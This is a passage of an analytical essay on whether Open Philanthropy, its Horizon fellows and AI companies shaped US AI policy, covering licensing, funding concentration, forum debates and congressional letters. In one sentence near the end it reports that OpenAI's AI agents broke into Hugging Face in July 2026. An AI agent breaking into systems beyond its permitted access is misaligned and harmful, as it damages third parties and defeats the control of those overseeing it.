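The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in January and February 2024 held views closer to Raji's. Most of them feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them played down the danger. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. The sample was small, though, and the questions were about companies rather than foundations. Kevin Wei, the lead author, was a fellow at RAND, so the study wasn't wholly independent of the organisations under suspicion.

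Later research by critics of the industry also concentrated on the companies. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news articles to identify 27 patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* says the methods resemble those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are good evidence of what companies do to gain influence, but weaker evidence of whether a particular rule changed as a result.

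### Who would gain from licensing

Raji argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing system, so it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Some licensing costs, such as legal fees and security reviews, would be much the same for every applicant and so would be a greater burden on a small company.

Levine gave Politico nearly the opposite argument. Rules for the most powerful models would put costs on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems would be exempt. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought any limit on who could work on "risky" AI would favour the companies already in the lead.

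Much of this disagreement comes from people having different small companies in mind. A start-up that uses someone else's model to build software for law firms would never come near a threshold such as the 10^26 operations in the executive order, so Levine's argument works well for it. But a start-up that wants to train a better model than OpenAI's, which is the kind OpenAI has most reason to fear, would have to cross the threshold and might have to satisfy a regulator who already knew OpenAI well.

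However, such a start-up would need a fortune anyway. An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that the argument about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". If getting a licence cost $10 million, it would add 1 per cent to the cost of a billion-dollar run. A long delay or a refusal would matter more than the fee, and an established company with other products to sell has an advantage in either case.

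Levine's argument also depends on keeping the threshold up to date. As chips improve, more companies can afford a run of 10^26 operations. A rule that at first covered three or four very large companies could later cover dozens unless a regulator raised the threshold.

Open-source developers have a separate objection, which I think is stronger than the one about cost. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back or monitor how people use them. A licence that required either would effectively forbid the open release of the most advanced models, even by a company as rich as Meta. Supporters of licensing would reply that a dangerous model nobody can recall is exactly what they want to prevent.

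The companies' behaviour doesn't clearly show that they expected to profit from regulation. Sam Altman publicly asked for licensing, but Wei and colleagues report that many companies which publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. That would be odd if they expected regulation to benefit them. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might have a narrower motive. They might want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to pay for it too.

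Open Philanthropy's defenders reply that its donors act from belief and not for profit. Good evidence supports this, including the foundation's warning in 2019 that premature regulation could be harmful. Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic complicates the defence, though it doesn't show that he gave the money to increase the stake's value.

Both sides tend to overestimate how much sincerity settles. The same former staffer said that industry can support people "who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs", without paying anyone to change their mind. A company could therefore benefit from a foundation whose staff are sincere. But by Carpenter and Moss's standard, benefiting from somebody else's campaign isn't capture, so critics would need evidence about what the companies themselves did. Altman's testimony is much better evidence of that than a grant to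 Horizon, though he didn't get the licensing law he asked for.

### Whether one risk crowds out another

The claim that catastrophic risk distracts people from current harms is easier to test than most of the charge, at least for the general public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

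The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two studies that asked this. They did not consistently make people less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the first study, concern about AI's capacity to cause such immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. The rise in the third study was smaller and not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.

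In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This pointed towards distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual level of significance after the same correction. The third study, which was larger, found a small change in the other direction that could easily have been chance. Together, the experiments are fairly strong evidence against the idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination.

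The survey experiments are weaker evidence about Congress. Someone filling in a survey can give both risks a high score, but a committee that spends a morning on bioweapons can't spend that morning on hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

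Even if officials had neglected current harms, talk of extinction might not have been the reason. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the steps of the distraction argument, including the claim that talk of extinction increases excitement about AI and investment in it. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT drew in the investment and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about catastrophe.

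Between June and November 2023, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on liability for AI-generated content, workers' rights, deepfakes and the use of AI to mislead voters. Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose office had the Horizon fellow from OpenAI, chaired a Judiciary subcommittee that held a series of "Oversight of AI" hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists one on election deepfakes. The bills and hearings are only modest evidence that Congress wasn't neglecting these issues, because introducing a bill or holding a hearing is much easier than passing a law.

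Money for work on current harms grew too. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work concerned mainly with AI's present effects. The foundations might have given more if nobody had been talking about extinction, but it is equally possible that the alarm made all AI work easier to fund.

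The best evidence on the other side is Biden's executive order, which used his strongest power over companies to address catastrophic risks. Nobody seems to have published a proper test of displacement, which would count hearings, bills and staff time by type of risk before and after 2023.

AI companies, like effective altruists, were trying to set the agenda. In 15 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts named agenda-setting as a way the companies influenced policy. The companies argued, among other things, that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Officials who accept this have a reason to reject rules about both bias and bioweapons.

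### How the story changed as others retold it

In Fortune's newsletter, Lazzaro called the foundation's influence covert. She also suggested that the network wanted to make money, which the Politico sentence she quoted did not say. She wrote that "Silicon Valley forces" were trying to sway officials from the inside, and ended by telling readers to understand the "commercial motives shaping our regulations".

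On TYT, a presenter said that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to mask the fellows' ties to "the company", apparently meaning the foundation. A colleague warned of a "wholesale takeover of our government". But the programme also reported Remco Zwetsloot's denial that Horizon screened applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Crediting Politico, it compared the arrangement to the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC paying for Middle East policy fellows in Congress. That comparison is more accurate than calling the foundation a company, because AIPAC promotes a cause and doesn't sell a product.

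The New American went furthest, writing that "deep-pocketed companies" were stirring up fears about AI to get policies "favorable to their bottom line". It also said that Raji thought Open Philanthropy wanted licensing because it would lock in the companies in its network. In the words quoted, Raji describes only what licensing would do, not why anyone wanted it. The article also puts an Open Philanthropy grant to the Center for AI Safety at $5.2 billion, presumably an error for $5.2 million. The larger figure is about 50 times everything the foundation had given CSET.

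The Daily Caller News Foundation described the foundation funded by Moskovitz and Tuna as left-wing and pointed to the couple's donations to Democrats. TYT, a left-wing programme, had used the same grants and job placements to warn about corporate power. The Chronicle of Philanthropy was less alarmed. In November, it described Horizon as a pipeline of "tech-savvy public servants", while noting that Horizon's first funder had also been an early backer of OpenAI.

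Some of the problems came from Politico's original story. It quoted Tim Stretton's remark about industry staff in Congress, which the Washington Examiner was still repeating in 2025. The Examiner's mistake about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and Congress also goes back to Politico, judging by a passage quoted in The New American. Lazzaro had repeated that mistake within days.

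## How the AI safety field responded

Effective altruists disagreed about Politico's reporting too. When someone posted the October story on the Effective Altruism Forum, some commenters accused Brendan Bordelon of insinuation, while others thought the funders' closeness to AI companies deserved the attention. Open Philanthropy's Mike Levine had already responded in the story. He denied that the foundation had screened or placed fellows, and said that Horizon had started the fellowship "as consultants to Open Phil" until it could set up a legal entity and pay salaries directly, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The consulting arrangement is in tension with his denial, because consultants normally do what their client asks.

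### Complaints about fairness

Forum readers who disliked the story said that Politico had demanded more of the movement's defenders than of its critics. On licensing, for example, one reader complained that after presenting Levine's argument about who would bear the cost, Politico reported that many experts disagreed but gave no argument for their side. The complaint is slightly unfair, because Politico did include Suresh Venkatasubramanian's view. But it gave him only about a sentence, which wasn't enough for someone new to the subject to judge who was right.

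Venkatasubramanian had also asked what grounds people had for predicting an AI takeover and how likely one was. This exasperated another reader, because effective altruists had written about both questions at great length and a reporter could have found their answers in a few minutes.

One participant on the Forum was unimpressed by the amount of writing on AI risk. Effective altruists expect malaria charities to produce measured results, the participant pointed out, yet were spending heavily on AI safety on the basis of arguments, while researchers' forecasts of when very powerful AI would arrive varied enormously. The participant also said that most posts on AI risk were full of jargon and written for people who already agreed, and that a journalist who joined the Forum to ask awkward questions would probably be downvoted. This seems a better explanation of the bad press than the malice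 some others suspected, since a reporter on a deadline will quote a computer scientist who speaks plainly before working through years of forum posts.

### The defence that such funding is ordinary

One commenter offered a testable defence of Horizon. The commenter guessed, with about 70 per cent confidence, that an honest comparison with other companies and foundations that court congressional staff and advise on legislation would not show Horizon to be unusually risky. The guess is well supported on scale and commercial conflicts, because AAAS had placed far more fellows and took money from AI companies to fund some of them. It is weaker on independence, because Horizon relied so heavily on one donor.

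Ben Buchanan gave a similar defence when the Washington Examiner asked him in 2026 about his move from CSET to the White House. He pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to hire AI experts. That is a good reply to critics who think the arrangement was a Democratic trick, but not to those who object to it under either president.

Even ordinary funding can have an odd result in a small field. A VentureBeat reporter following up Bordelon's stories found that three people interviewed about AI security all had close ties to effective altruism. One of them, RAND researcher Sella Nevo, thought it plausible that AI models would matter to national security within two years, for instance because someone could misuse them to develop biological weapons. Three interviews are too few to show how common such ties were, but an official who wanted advice on the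 same subject would have been calling people from the same small field, and might not have noticed how much they had in common.

VentureBeat also repeated a Washington biosecurity researcher's remark to Politico that funders linked to effective altruism were "an epic infiltration" in policy circles. Open Philanthropy was a large funder of biosecurity, so the researcher may have seen its influence up close, or may equally have lost out on its grants. Readers cannot tell, because Politico quoted the researcher anonymously.

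### Conflicts of interest and the dominant funder

Some effective altruists thought Politico was right about conflicts of interest, even if it was wrong about much else. One commenter, who had no patience with people who sneer at the movement, still thought it very reasonable to ask about the investments, board seats and marriage that connected Open Philanthropy to AI companies. The commenter believed the foundation had tried hard not to use Horizon's fellows for its senior staff's private benefit, but did not think people who trusted it less were arguing in bad faith.

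Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. When he was leaving Open Philanthropy to work on policy, he told Forum readers that the foundation would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its grants, especially given his wife's job. A commenter replied that the conflict was more alarming in someone trying to influence national policy, and that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development. Karnofsky answered that it was up to his wife what to do with her Anthropic shares, and that they carried important voting rights. In another exchange, he said that she had pledged 80 per cent of them to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and that he regularly opened meetings by disclosing the connection.

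Disclosure of this kind lets the people Karnofsky advises directly discount his advice, but it doesn't help people who later read a policy he helped with. He had joined Anthropic by February 2025, when Fortune reported on his move, and an official who meets him now at least knows whom he works for.

A separate discussion was about whether AI safety funders should own part of an AI company at all. One of Anthropic's early investors described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and thought Moskovitz's was similar. The policy is attractive because the donor gets richer when safety work is most urgent. But a critic replied that an investment can look like an endorsement and make it socially harder to speak out against the company later, an objection that applies even to investors who give away all their profits.

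Nonprofits and smaller donors in the field also complained about concentrated funding, but they worried about Open Philanthropy's power over them rather than over Congress, which was the concern of the critics quoted in Politico. A person who had advised on another fund's grants estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and often about 80 per cent of a grantee's budget. Groups doing work that Good Ventures would not fund could reach perhaps a quarter of the available money, and had to be between one and a half and three times as good to get any. These groups included think tanks outside the United States that did not want to seem under American influence.

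Open Philanthropy replied that nobody should expect one funder to do everything. That November, Luke Muehlhauser told Forum readers in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that the foundation had limited money, staff and knowledge, that it could not do many useful things or was not well suited to them, and that, like most funders, it turned down the vast majority of what it saw. This is all reasonable, and the foundation could hardly be blamed for a shortage of other donors, but when one funder provides most of the money, its ordinary refusals determine which organisations exist.

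Eleven months later, the foundation, Coefficient Giving, conceded much of the point in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It accepts that it and Good Ventures hold a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and asks other donors to correct its blind spots. As an example, it says it was slow to see that technical safety research was becoming more valuable as AI improved, and was glad that a smaller fund had paid for some of that work in the meantime.

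The same essay contains an argument that Politico's critics could have used. The foundation explains that money for policy work is less interchangeable than money for direct services, because a policy group's sources of funding affect its position and influence. A bed net works equally well whoever pays for it, but a report on chip exports may be less effective if its readers distrust the donor.

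### Whether quiet influence was the mistake

A third group thought the field was wrong to rely on insiders at all. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, had argued that effective altruist institutions did not want to fund public campaigns for a pause because the campaigns could reduce their influence with AI companies. A commenter brought this up in the thread about the October story and called the dynamic unhealthy. By March 2026, according to Transformer, Elmore had accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

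Elmore's group would have liked the money, and a foundation can turn down a pause campaign because it thinks a pause is a bad idea or that the campaign will fail. Her public statements don't rule out those explanations. Her earlier argument is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's motives. An organisation that works through private access to companies and officials risks losing that access if it criticises them in public.

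The executive order was this group's best evidence. After Biden signed it, a sceptic on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, put the chance at about 40 per cent that respected people from different parts of the field would clearly call it largely unhelpful by late 2025. One possible reason the sceptic listed was that the order had moved safety people into impressive-looking government jobs with little power. In 2025, after Trump had revoked the order, an advocate on the same site argued that the field had been careless to push for something only one party supported. The advocate's own rule had been to insist on sponsors from both parties for any bill the field endorsed.

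The advocate has a point, since the order lasted less than fifteen months, but in October 2023 a bipartisan law was not an available alternative. The closest thing to one was the framework that Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed the following April, which was still far from a statute. Public campaigning takes time to change votes, and someone still has to explain the bill to the senators. A Horizon fellow in a Republican office might help a bill get its second sponsor.

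Deborah Raji objected to the foundation's choice of risks and the rules it favoured, so more openness would not have satisfied her either. She would presumably have disliked a public campaign for licensing as much as a private one.

Some people worried about extinction complained that Horizon was doing too little for their cause, and in one Forum discussion they argued over whether it took the danger seriously enough. A defender called this the wrong question, because Horizon did not claim to share the concern and would be deceiving people if it secretly acted on it. The defender said that some of Horizon's people were personally worried about extinction and some were not. The defender also said that a donor who cared only about that risk should ask whether placing generally capable technology experts would help, and could reasonably decide that it wouldn't.

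This exchange is useful evidence on whether Horizon was steering fellows towards a common agenda, because donors worried about extinction would have welcomed such steering, and some of them doubted it was happening.

### Open lobbying and work with conservatives

In February 2024 Politico reported that AI safety groups had begun registered lobbying in Washington. Registered lobbyists must publicly report whom they work for, the issues they raise and the money involved, so outsiders can learn more about them than about a fellow working in the House. This addressed part of the complaint about secrecy. Only the timing suggests that the October and December stories prompted the change, and this is weak evidence because any group with a legislative programme had good reason to lobby after the attention AI received in 2023.

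Some of the money has since gone openly into elections. Transformer reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and that the company's employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four such candidates. Private foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns, so Coefficient Giving could not have made these donations.

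The foundation still pursues its older strategy of building expertise. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announces the hiring of Caleb Watney, who co-founded the think tank Institute for Progress, to lead the foundation's AI policy work in Washington. Alexander Berger told Smith in 2026 that, before governments were ready to regulate, philanthropy could train technical experts "who could then get hired by the regulators down the line". Berger gave this as a reason for the grants, though critics in 2023 had accused the foundation of planning much the same thing.

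Horizon's placements at the Heritage Foundation and in Republican offices were not necessarily a response to the criticism. Two of the senators in Politico's October story, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, were Republicans, so Horizon was already placing people with both parties before the story appeared. Republican control of Washington from January 2025 would have been reason enough to make more placements with Republicans.

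Some people in the field worried about the limits Good Ventures was setting on its funding. One critic argued that it was encouraging AI policy work to become partisan, because any group that depended on its money might fear losing all of it by engaging with the right. Someone else replied that Horizon, one of its largest policy grantees, deliberately placed fellows in offices of both parties. Muehlhauser made the same point in the discussion after his November 2024 statement. He also said that his team had always been able to find money elsewhere for right-of-centre work, and that the real shortage was of projects to fund.

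The two sides were partly talking about different things. Good Ventures would pay for a neutral institute to work with Republicans, but it was less willing to fund conservative institutions themselves. The foundation confirmed this in an October 2025 essay, writing that some conservative groups that might do influential work on AI "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". It suggested that right-of-centre groups find donors who are identifiably right of centre. That may be sound advice about persuasion, but it also means the field's largest donor leaves part of the political spectrum to other donors while Republicans hold the presidency.

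### More donors, a new name and less talk of effective altruism

Coefficient Giving says it directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by mid-November. According to Forbes, the 2025 commitments included money from Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Lucy Southworth, who is married to Google co-founder Larry Page.

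Little of this seems to have reached AI policy. The new donors' best-known projects are the fund against lead poisoning and another to speed up economic growth, each with more than $100 million. When Coefficient described its outside fundraising to Transformer in 2026, it cited more than $300 million for global health and wellbeing. For AI, Coefficient mostly advises other donors on their own giving, and in October 2025 it was advising more than 20. It sometimes offers to match their gifts so that a grantee can depend less on Good Ventures.

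Funding may not have become much less concentrated, because Good Ventures is giving so much more. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its staff expected about $1 billion of the year's AI grants to come from Good Ventures, and an unspecified additional amount from dozens of others. A typical grant now needs the active approval of just one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This is sensible for a funder that wants to move fast, but it leaves large decisions to very few people.

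No source links the search for other donors to Politico's reporting. The foundation's stated reasons are that policy groups are more effective with varied funding, that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source, and that the field needs more money overall. The first two reasons are close to the criticism, and a grantee that had seen how the press treated Horizon would have had another reason to want more donors.

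Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In its account of the change, it said that outsiders treated it as synonymous with Good Ventures, that people often confused it with better-known organisations, and that staff no longer thought "Open" fitted. Its first communications director arrived in the summer of 2024 and began to review how it presented itself. The leadership debated a new name in February 2025, and a naming agency came up with the one they chose. The account doesn't mention bad press. The foundation might have preferred to leave that out, but the stated reasons are enough to explain the decision, which came two years after the stories.

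"Open" had originally referred partly to an unusual degree of transparency. In its early years the foundation published notes of nearly every conversation with an expert, and wrote about the possible drawbacks of people it had hired. It says this "didn't scale well". The new name came with a new website, where each fund lists the donors who agree to be named and shows a selection of its grants. These selections replaced a single central database. For anyone who agreed with Politico that the public should know who pays for AI policy, the list of donors is an improvement, but the loss of the database is a step backwards. Outsiders had been able to check much of the October story because the foundation published such thorough records of its grants.

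Leading figures have also moved away from the name effective altruism. Cari Tuna told Forbes that she prefers to "emphasize the ideas over the label". Berger still likes the aim of using reason and evidence to help people, but told Smith that the movement had taken many reputational hits and that much of his staff came from outside it. FTX's collapse gave both a bigger reason to be careful than Politico's coverage did. It came nearly a year before the first story about fellows, and Forbes attributes the movement's unwanted attention to its ties with Sam Bankman-Fried. The stories may have added to the damage, but nobody has singled them out as the cause.

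The separation is only partial. Berger said Coefficient still funds much of the movement's infrastructure. Dario and Daniela Amodei have also distanced themselves from the movement, according to Transformer. Yet nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

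### Moskovitz's stake and the money to come

The transfer of Moskovitz's Anthropic stake is most clearly connected to the criticism. Tuna told Forbes that the couple moved the shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 to put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". She was answering a complaint that Politico's stories had helped spread, although she didn't mention Politico in the quotes Forbes published. Forbes adds that neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

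Moskovitz can no longer profit personally from those shares, which is what most people mean by a conflict of interest. The transfer came more than a year after the October story, so it doesn't affect what Stretton and others could fairly say in 2023. The size of the resulting charitable fund also depends on how well Anthropic does, so a regulation that halved the company's value would leave the couple with less to give away, though no poorer themselves.

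Coefficient now argues that events have vindicated its early interest in AI. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI asked Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient had helped to start, to help analyse the attack. Berger told Smith that his colleagues' early bets "look quite prescient", and that this kind of independent expertise would not exist without philanthropy. The incident makes the foundation's concerns harder to dismiss as far-fetched, but it has less bearing on whether one foundation should supply so much of the expertise. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

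The technology news site TNW argued in September 2026 that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", because the next large sums would come from shares in the companies under examination. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and many of its employees are likely to give to AI safety groups if the company goes public. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. When he told Berger that people saw it as the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied that it was "definitely not".

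Nonprofits that might receive this money differ in their policies on gifts. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it has turned down other gifts to protect its reputation for impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of the technology, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

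## 2023 to 2026: the stories in Congress and in later fights over AI regulation

### The House Science Committee's letter to NIST

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of the standards agency NIST, to ask how it would choose the outside researchers it paid to work on AI safety. NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute to do much of its work under the executive order. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, lists the signatories as the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas; its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren; and the leaders of both parties on two subcommittees, Mike Collins, Jay Obernolte, Haley Stevens and Foushee.

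The lawmakers objected partly to the procedure. They could find no funding notice, announced competition or public posting for the awards, according to *Lawmakers Push NIST for Transparency in AI Research Funding* (Riotta, 2023). NIST had not discussed the awards when it briefed congressional staff three days earlier.

The House members also doubted the quality of the research NIST was about to fund. They wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not been revised in response to expert criticism. Researchers disagreed even about the field's scope and definitions. The criticism was reasonable, since the field published much of its work on its own websites and forums. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023), the members wanted to avoid paying for tests that didn't measure what they were supposed to, or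 for research that companies kept secret. They thought good tests for successive language models could take years to develop, but Biden had given NIST 270 days to write its guidance.

The lawmakers were particularly concerned about a planned research partnership between NIST and RAND, according to VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*. Foushee's press release mentions neither RAND nor effective altruism. The letter came a day before Politico's story about RAND and the executive order, so that story can't have prompted it, but the October story about fellows might have.

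That October story named the House Science Committee as one of the offices with a Horizon fellow. Two months later, the committee's leaders sent one of the most sceptical official letters about AI safety research that year. The fellow may have helped write the letter or had nothing to do with it, but having a fellow did not stop the committee from questioning the field.

NIST did not immediately comment when Riotta asked about the letter. On 19 December it requested public advice on how developers should test their models, a step the order already required. The request did not cover how NIST would choose whom to fund.

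The institute had very little money to award. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI auditing, told VentureBeat it was an "unfunded mandate". In January 2024 four senators asked for $10 million to set it up, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Three of them, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, had Horizon fellows in their offices, according to Politico. The fourth, Maria Cantwell, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which also had a Horizon fellow.

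This looks like the pattern critics had warned about, but three signatories of the House letter also wanted more money for NIST's safety institute. Stevens and Obernolte led a House request for $10 million in February 2024, and Lofgren joined them (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). They came from both parties and distrusted how NIST was handing out grants, but they still wanted it to have a safety institute. Anthropic had also asked Congress to give NIST another $15 million in April 2023. In March 2024, Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million for the institute.

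VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* later reported claims by at least two anonymous sources that NIST employees had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy. The staff reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat did not say whether its sources worked at NIST, so it is hard to know how widespread the objections were.

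Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, answered that the order required work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". He also sympathised with scientists who were used to careful measurement and now had to design tests for hypothetical risks. Christiano became head of AI safety in April. He had helped to develop the training method behind ChatGPT, so NIST had an ordinary reason to want him. Excluding everyone with ties to the movement would have left the institute with few experts on dangerous AI to choose from.

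### Senator Cruz's letters about agency staff

Ted Cruz used Politico's reporting more persistently than anyone else in Congress. In 2024 he was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, but Democrats controlled the Senate, so he could not issue a subpoena by himself.

On 1 July he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Transportation Department to ask whether they were using the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) to bring in staff for Biden's AI order. In the letter to the NSF, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, he cited Politico's October story for the concern that fellows were shaping policy to benefit their funders. He also cited Politico's 2022 report on Eric Schmidt and a March 2024 New York Post article, which reported that Dustin Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security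 Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department through the IPA.

Cruz first questioned how agencies had met all the order's 180-day deadlines, as the White House said they had, when they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. He wrote to the NSF that agencies would have had to hire more staff, pause other projects, give existing employees more duties, or bring in fellows from outside.

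*Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the letters, replaces the first three possibilities with an ellipsis, so the quotation reads as if agencies "would have had to" bring in fellows. Axios' *Scoop*, an early report on the letters, repeats the shortened version. But the omitted possibilities are the likelier explanation, since many of the 180-day tasks involved reports and guidance, which existing officials routinely write.

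Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. The donors he named were Schmidt, who no longer ran Google, and Moskovitz, who had left Facebook in 2008. He also mentioned officials who had worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but this does not show that the companies were still paying them. He misidentified one of these officials, Christiano, as the head of the AI Safety Institute, whose director was Elizabeth Kelly.

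AI companies did help pay for fellows in Congress through the AAAS programme, but Cruz's letters covered only the executive branch.

His requests were better than his reasoning, because complete answers would have shown who employed the fellows and whether the agencies had needed them. He asked for the name of everyone working at the agencies under the IPA and similar schemes, what they did, and a copy of each written agreement. He also asked how many existing employees had taken on AI work and how much of their time it took. The federal government had no list of the people working under these schemes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found in 2022 that the personnel office did not know how often agencies used the IPA.

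Cruz set a deadline of 15 July. The NSF had not answered an earlier approach from his staff, and no reply from any of the four agencies has become public. Axios suggested that a Republican victory in November could lead to a long investigation. Republicans won the Senate, and Cruz became the committee's chairman in January 2025, which gave him much more power to get the documents. By then a new president was about to revoke the order and replace most of the officials involved. Cruz's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked about the issue in April 2026.

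### The letters about RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI

On 13 September 2024, Cruz sent Jason Matheny a letter that combined Politico's story about RAND with an older Republican complaint that the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to remove posts. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, Cruz presented the order's safety rules as a way to control what Americans could see and say. As evidence, he cited RAND's work on misinformation, including two contracts from the Department of Homeland Security and a paper suggesting possible rules for moderating content from AI systems.

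RAND had done that work, but it has little to do with the order's reporting requirements, which covered weapons, cyber attacks and the security of model weights. The two contracts date from September 2021 and June 2022, both before ChatGPT came out. RAND researchers who study false claims online may have no projects in common with those who study bioweapons.

Cruz asked RAND to explain its part in the order and to identify the staff who had worked on it. He also asked who at RAND had been paid by another organisation since January 2021, a good question given the Horizon fellows there. He asked about federal grants on misinformation or AI, and about meetings, according to Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). He gave RAND two weeks to respond. If RAND did, its response has not become public.

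The letter also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The phrase usually means that a company funds or controls the charity, as Google does with Google.org, but OpenAI and Anthropic did neither. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna funded Open Philanthropy, mostly from a Facebook fortune, and Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI. Cruz's footnote cites Politico's February 2024 story on lobbying, whose headline describes billionaires funding people who fear AI.

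Cruz could have accurately complained about Moskovitz's shares, Karnofsky's marriage and the old seat on OpenAI's board. Those ties are good reasons to ask how the foundation made decisions about AI policy, but they do not make it part of either company. Cruz's phrase became a little less far-fetched when Moskovitz's shares were transferred to a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, though Anthropic still does not control the money.

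Two months later, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about foreign influence, asking the Justice Department to look into the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded. Cruz thought it should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to disclose it. He wrote the letter on 21 November and released it in early December. The law firm note *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024) confirms the November date.

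Cruz set out his evidence in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*. The Centre had its main office and most of its directors abroad, and its American branch had only a "virtual office". Its staff had spoken at a Senate forum, commented on federal proposals and met policymakers. It had joined the NIST safety institute's consortium, and NIST had cited it several times in draft guidance on the misuse of AI models. That week it was holding a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute.

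These activities were mostly public, and they do look like attempts to influence policy. The legal argument was less complete, because the passages Cruz quoted apply the Act to agents of a foreign principal, and he described the Centre itself as the principal. He would have needed to show that it was acting for someone else, such as the British government, or that its American branch or staff were acting as its agents. A joint conference and some shared research are weak evidence that the British government was giving the Centre orders.

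FedScoop reported that the Centre said it was independent and would cooperate. No finding against it has become public. In February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which made a prosecution over conference papers and public comments very unlikely.

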